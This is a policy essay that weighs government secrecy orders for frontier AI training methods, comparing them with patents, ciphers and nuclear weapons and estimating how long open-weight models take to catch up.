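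A training method that requires a data centre is useless to a criminal who doesn't have one. The bigger worry is a cheap technique that improves a model anyone can download. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a small team could make a public model more capable with better prompts, some extra training or supporting software.

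Secrecy alone is a poor way to slow AI development, because a company under a secrecy order can keep using its method while its competitors are held back. Secrecy may also work against the aim of staying ahead of China. A government with that aim might want American companies to share their methods with one another, which a government trying to slow AI down would want to prevent.

### How does AI compare with patents, ciphers and bombs?

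Five features helped determine how well secrecy worked in the earlier cases. Frontier AI resembles the bomb in one of them, and only partly.

| | Patented inventions | Ciphers | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce physical input** | Usually none | None | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, mostly for large training runs |
| **People who know** | The inventor and some colleagues | A few dozen civilian researchers around 1980 | A small group of physicists at first, then cleared staff | Perhaps tens of thousands |
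| **Independent discovery** | Possible at any time | After 2 to 4 years for public-key methods and 16 for differential cryptanalysis | Expected by Congress as early as 1946 | Often within months |
| **Civilian demand** | Varies | Low until people shopped and banked online | None for bombs, some for nuclear power | Very high |
| **Detecting a breach** | Easy if the inventor publishes | Hard if a foreign government keeps quiet | Tests are visible, but centrifuge plants can be hidden | Easy for a publication, hard for a stolen method |

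#### Chips are scarce, but research needs few of them

Even with a good design, a bomb-maker needs uranium or plutonium. Chips are less of a barrier in AI, because researchers can test many ideas with very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or about 10^21 operations in total. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who also co-wrote *Governing AI R&D*, knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

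Training a frontier model takes far more computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, eight of them could complete 10^21 operations in under four days but would need about 1,000 years for 10^26. Finishing the larger job in three months would take about 32,000 chips, which are much harder to hide than eight.

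Some research needs a large data centre. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that several of the most important methods give different benefits at different scales. A rival who steals a method also needs the chips to use it.

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms, more than extra computing power, had driven recent progress. If so, a government has more reason to keep methods secret and less equipment to monitor. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous commenter called Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. Another commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not all, so the most capable may have used more than 10^26 operations.

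#### Too many people know

In the early 1980s the NSA could keep track of a few dozen civilian cryptographers. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people could help advance frontier AI. His estimates range from thousands, counting only the technical staff of leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer.

These people also work in ways that spread knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 routes by which a method could leak. Methods sit in code, documents, slides and people's memories, and some of the most valuable can be stated briefly. Workshop participants said the idea behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The experts thought even weak attackers had a good chance of getting secrets from people, for example through a careless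 remark at a conference.

The RAND report describes five levels of protection, each designed to withstand a more capable attacker. The first two are ordinary good practice that any company with valuable software might follow. The third adds separate networks, formal labels for sensitive information, and programmes to catch disloyal staff. The top two would change how a laboratory works. Researchers might have to undergo government-style vetting, work in shielded rooms, and accept limits on their travel and communication. Companies might need government help with some of this.

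At every level above the first, the main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people understand the whole. This can slow research, as Szilard complained it did in the wartime bomb project.

A secrecy order would add little at a company that already keeps its methods secret. It would mainly silence universities and companies that do publish. Employees could also face prison for taking a method to a new employer, a penalty that an ordinary confidentiality agreement cannot impose.

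#### Other people will find it, and customers will pay them to

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give their owners an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. A product can also reveal that an idea works. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before answering, its competitors know that such a model is possible and worth trying to build.

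Customer demand gives those competitors a reason to try. Strong encryption had few civilian buyers until the 1990s, but frontier AI already has a huge market, and customers who lose access to one model can often switch to another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that four open-weight models ranked directly behind the four best closed ones in September.

#### A breach may be invisible

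A stolen method is harder to recognise than a forbidden paper or a company's weights that have been made public. If a foreign laboratory's next model is unexpectedly good, its engineers may have stolen the method, discovered it themselves or trained their model on an American model's answers. Scher suggests testing models for unexplained jumps in ability, but admits that a jump would only be a reason to investigate, because nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely from what went into it.

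He lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on research, from rewards for whistleblowers to undercover operations. He expects whistleblowers and traditional spying to be the best ways to find hidden projects, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. One of his more promising ideas is to inspect the code that people run in large, known data centres. Someone who discovered a banned method on a few hidden chips would probably want a large data centre to exploit it, and inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method there.

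Secret projects would be harder to detect if AI systems did most of the research. Such a project now needs skilled people, any of whom might report it, but later it might need only chips and a capable model. On the other hand, a government could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than it would face for monitoring scientists.

### How long could an order protect a lead?

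The delay before open-weight models catch up gives a rough answer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the closed model it had matched, Claude Fable 5.1, was 93 days old.

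The table compares several estimates of this lag with a one-year secrecy order, the same length as a peacetime patent order before renewal. It assumes the order starts when the leading company releases its model.

| Comparison | Lag | Part of the year left after others catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release | 64 days | 82% |
| Mozilla's estimate, based on how long a task models can complete | About 4.4 months | 63% |
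| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on release | 175 days | 52% |
| Best open-weight model at hacking | 6 to 7 months | 42% to 50% |

The last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. The lag therefore depends on the ability, and it is longer for cyber, which worried the US government most in 2026. Even so, for about half the term of a one-year secrecy order, anyone would be able to download a model with the ability the order was meant to protect.

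These figures measure how long it takes to match a score, whereas an order protects a method. A competitor may reach the same score another way, leaving the original method secret but much less valuable. The lag also excludes the time before release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory discovers a method six months before it releases a model, and competitors match the model three months after release, an order issued at discovery could protect a nine-month lead, while one issued at release would protect only three months. But officials can act that early only if they know about unreleased research.

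A secrecy order might lengthen the lag if followers depend heavily on published American research. But the lag exists at a time when the leading American companies already keep most of their methods to themselves. Scher expects that if those companies leaked nothing, outsiders could still learn from open-source work, perhaps several months behind the frontier. Neither an American secrecy order nor a US ban on open weights would bind Moonshot or any other Chinese developer. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

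A different kind of evidence concerns developers with fewer chips. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. An earlier study put this reduction at about threefold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. If the needed computing power falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer with one-tenth of the leader's computing power catches up after:

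*years = log 10 / log r*

That is about two years at the threefold rate, ten months at 16-fold and seven months at 60-fold. The two higher rates may be overestimates, because some older models in the comparison used far more computing power than they needed, which made later models look unusually efficient. If the true rate is nearer threefold, secrecy could hold back a poorly equipped rival for much longer than a well-equipped one.

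A lead of a few months can still be useful, because companies could repair many software flaws in that time. Such a lead could also become more valuable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, a three-month lead would mean a larger gap in capability than it does now.

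### What would secrecy cost?

Compulsory secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to make AI safe. Methods that make a model more useful often also make it easier to control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. They think a rival that had obtained this method before its publication could have greatly improved every model it trained, which is the kind of advantage a secrecy law would try to deny. But the same method helps developers make models follow their intentions. If officials had classified it, university researchers could not have studied its faults or improved it.

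Secrecy can also leave other developers exposed to a danger that one company already understands, as happened when IBM kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis. A laboratory that found a flaw in a common safety technique might be unable to warn its competitors. Secrecy would probably also reduce later invention, as Gross found for wartime patents.

Secrecy already weakens outside scrutiny. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR was free to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and to describe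 roughly what kind, but a government order could forbid even that.

Secrecy may lead legislatures to write laws based on wrong information. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret from competitors, and Anthropic disclosed in December that outsiders had generally overestimated how much it used. It had earlier supported a California law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which it called a starting point. McCandlish now says that this threshold alone could miss some capable models, and since June the company has recommended one of 10^25. Anthropic's own secrecy had hidden the number that lawmakers needed. It chose to reveal that number even though doing so could help competitors, but under a secrecy law it might have needed permission.

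Members of Congress could still ask for secret briefings, but they could not easily check what officials told them with independent experts. In 1979 the Energy Department classified letters that scientists and a private citizen had sent to members of Congress about the department's secrecy rules. In 2026 the government's refusal to publish its review framework also hampered the reviews, since companies that officials had not briefed might not take part, as Semafor reported.

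Under compulsory secrecy, the public would learn late what AI models can do. A hospital or water company can't prepare for attacks by a model it has never heard of, and workers can't plan for an ability that only a few officials and engineers know about. A government can avoid this problem by keeping a method secret while letting the company describe the resulting model.

### Does it matter that publication cannot be undone?

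Supporters of secrecy can reply, as Judge Warren reasoned in the *Progressive* case, that a mistaken order can be corrected later but a mistaken publication cannot. This reasoning is strongest for model weights and for working instructions to attack a particular system. It is weaker for a training method, because nobody can undo an independent discovery either. If another laboratory would publish the same method in four months, an order postpones the permanent harm by four months. That delay may prevent a great deal of damage if software companies use it to repair their systems, but if nobody acts, the danger will be the same when the method is published.

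The harm from an order can also outlast it. Some firms that wartime orders drove out of a field did not return afterward. Officials also have little reason to lift an order, because they might be blamed for releasing a dangerous paper but are rarely blamed for keeping a harmless one secret.

The reply therefore supports a short delay better than permanent secrecy, and only when officials can estimate how likely the harm is.

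### Narrower options

The least restrictive measure is to require better security without forbidding anyone to publish. If the aim is to keep the technology from a rival, Congress could require frontier companies to reach the third security level in the RAND report, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider achievable within recognisable company structures. This would hinder spies while leaving university researchers free to give talks, and it would probably face fewer constitutional objections than a ban on publication. It would not stop a well-funded intelligence service, and the higher levels that might do so would burden research much more.

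A time-limited order is better suited to preventing misuse. Congress could let an agency ask a judge for a delay of three to six months, which is about as long as a lead seems to last. To extend it, the agency would have to show that the information was still unknown elsewhere and that defenders were using the time. This approach works better for instructions on exploiting a software flaw than for a general training method, which may leave defenders with nothing to repair.

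Congress could also keep methods secret while requiring companies to report what their models can do. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend in *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it to be an assistant. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. Both companies showed how fast their models were improving without revealing their methods. Pretraining loss is only a partial measure, because it leaves out the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

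Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measurements: how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

This is a better arrangement than full secrecy, and Arnold's middle tier already combines public disclosure with protected methods. But METR's experience suggests that companies alone should not decide what evaluators may reveal. A law could let evaluators appeal a redaction to someone who has seen the evidence and has no stake in the company.

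None of these options would slow AI development much, and they are not designed to. To do that, a government would have to restrict research or training runs directly, and other countries would have to accept similar limits. Scher guesses that an enforced international ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law, but he calls the figure speculative. Secrecy might help enforce such a ban by keeping existing methods from people who want to break it. A country that tried secrecy alone would stop its own researchers from sharing their work, but developers elsewhere would continue theirs.
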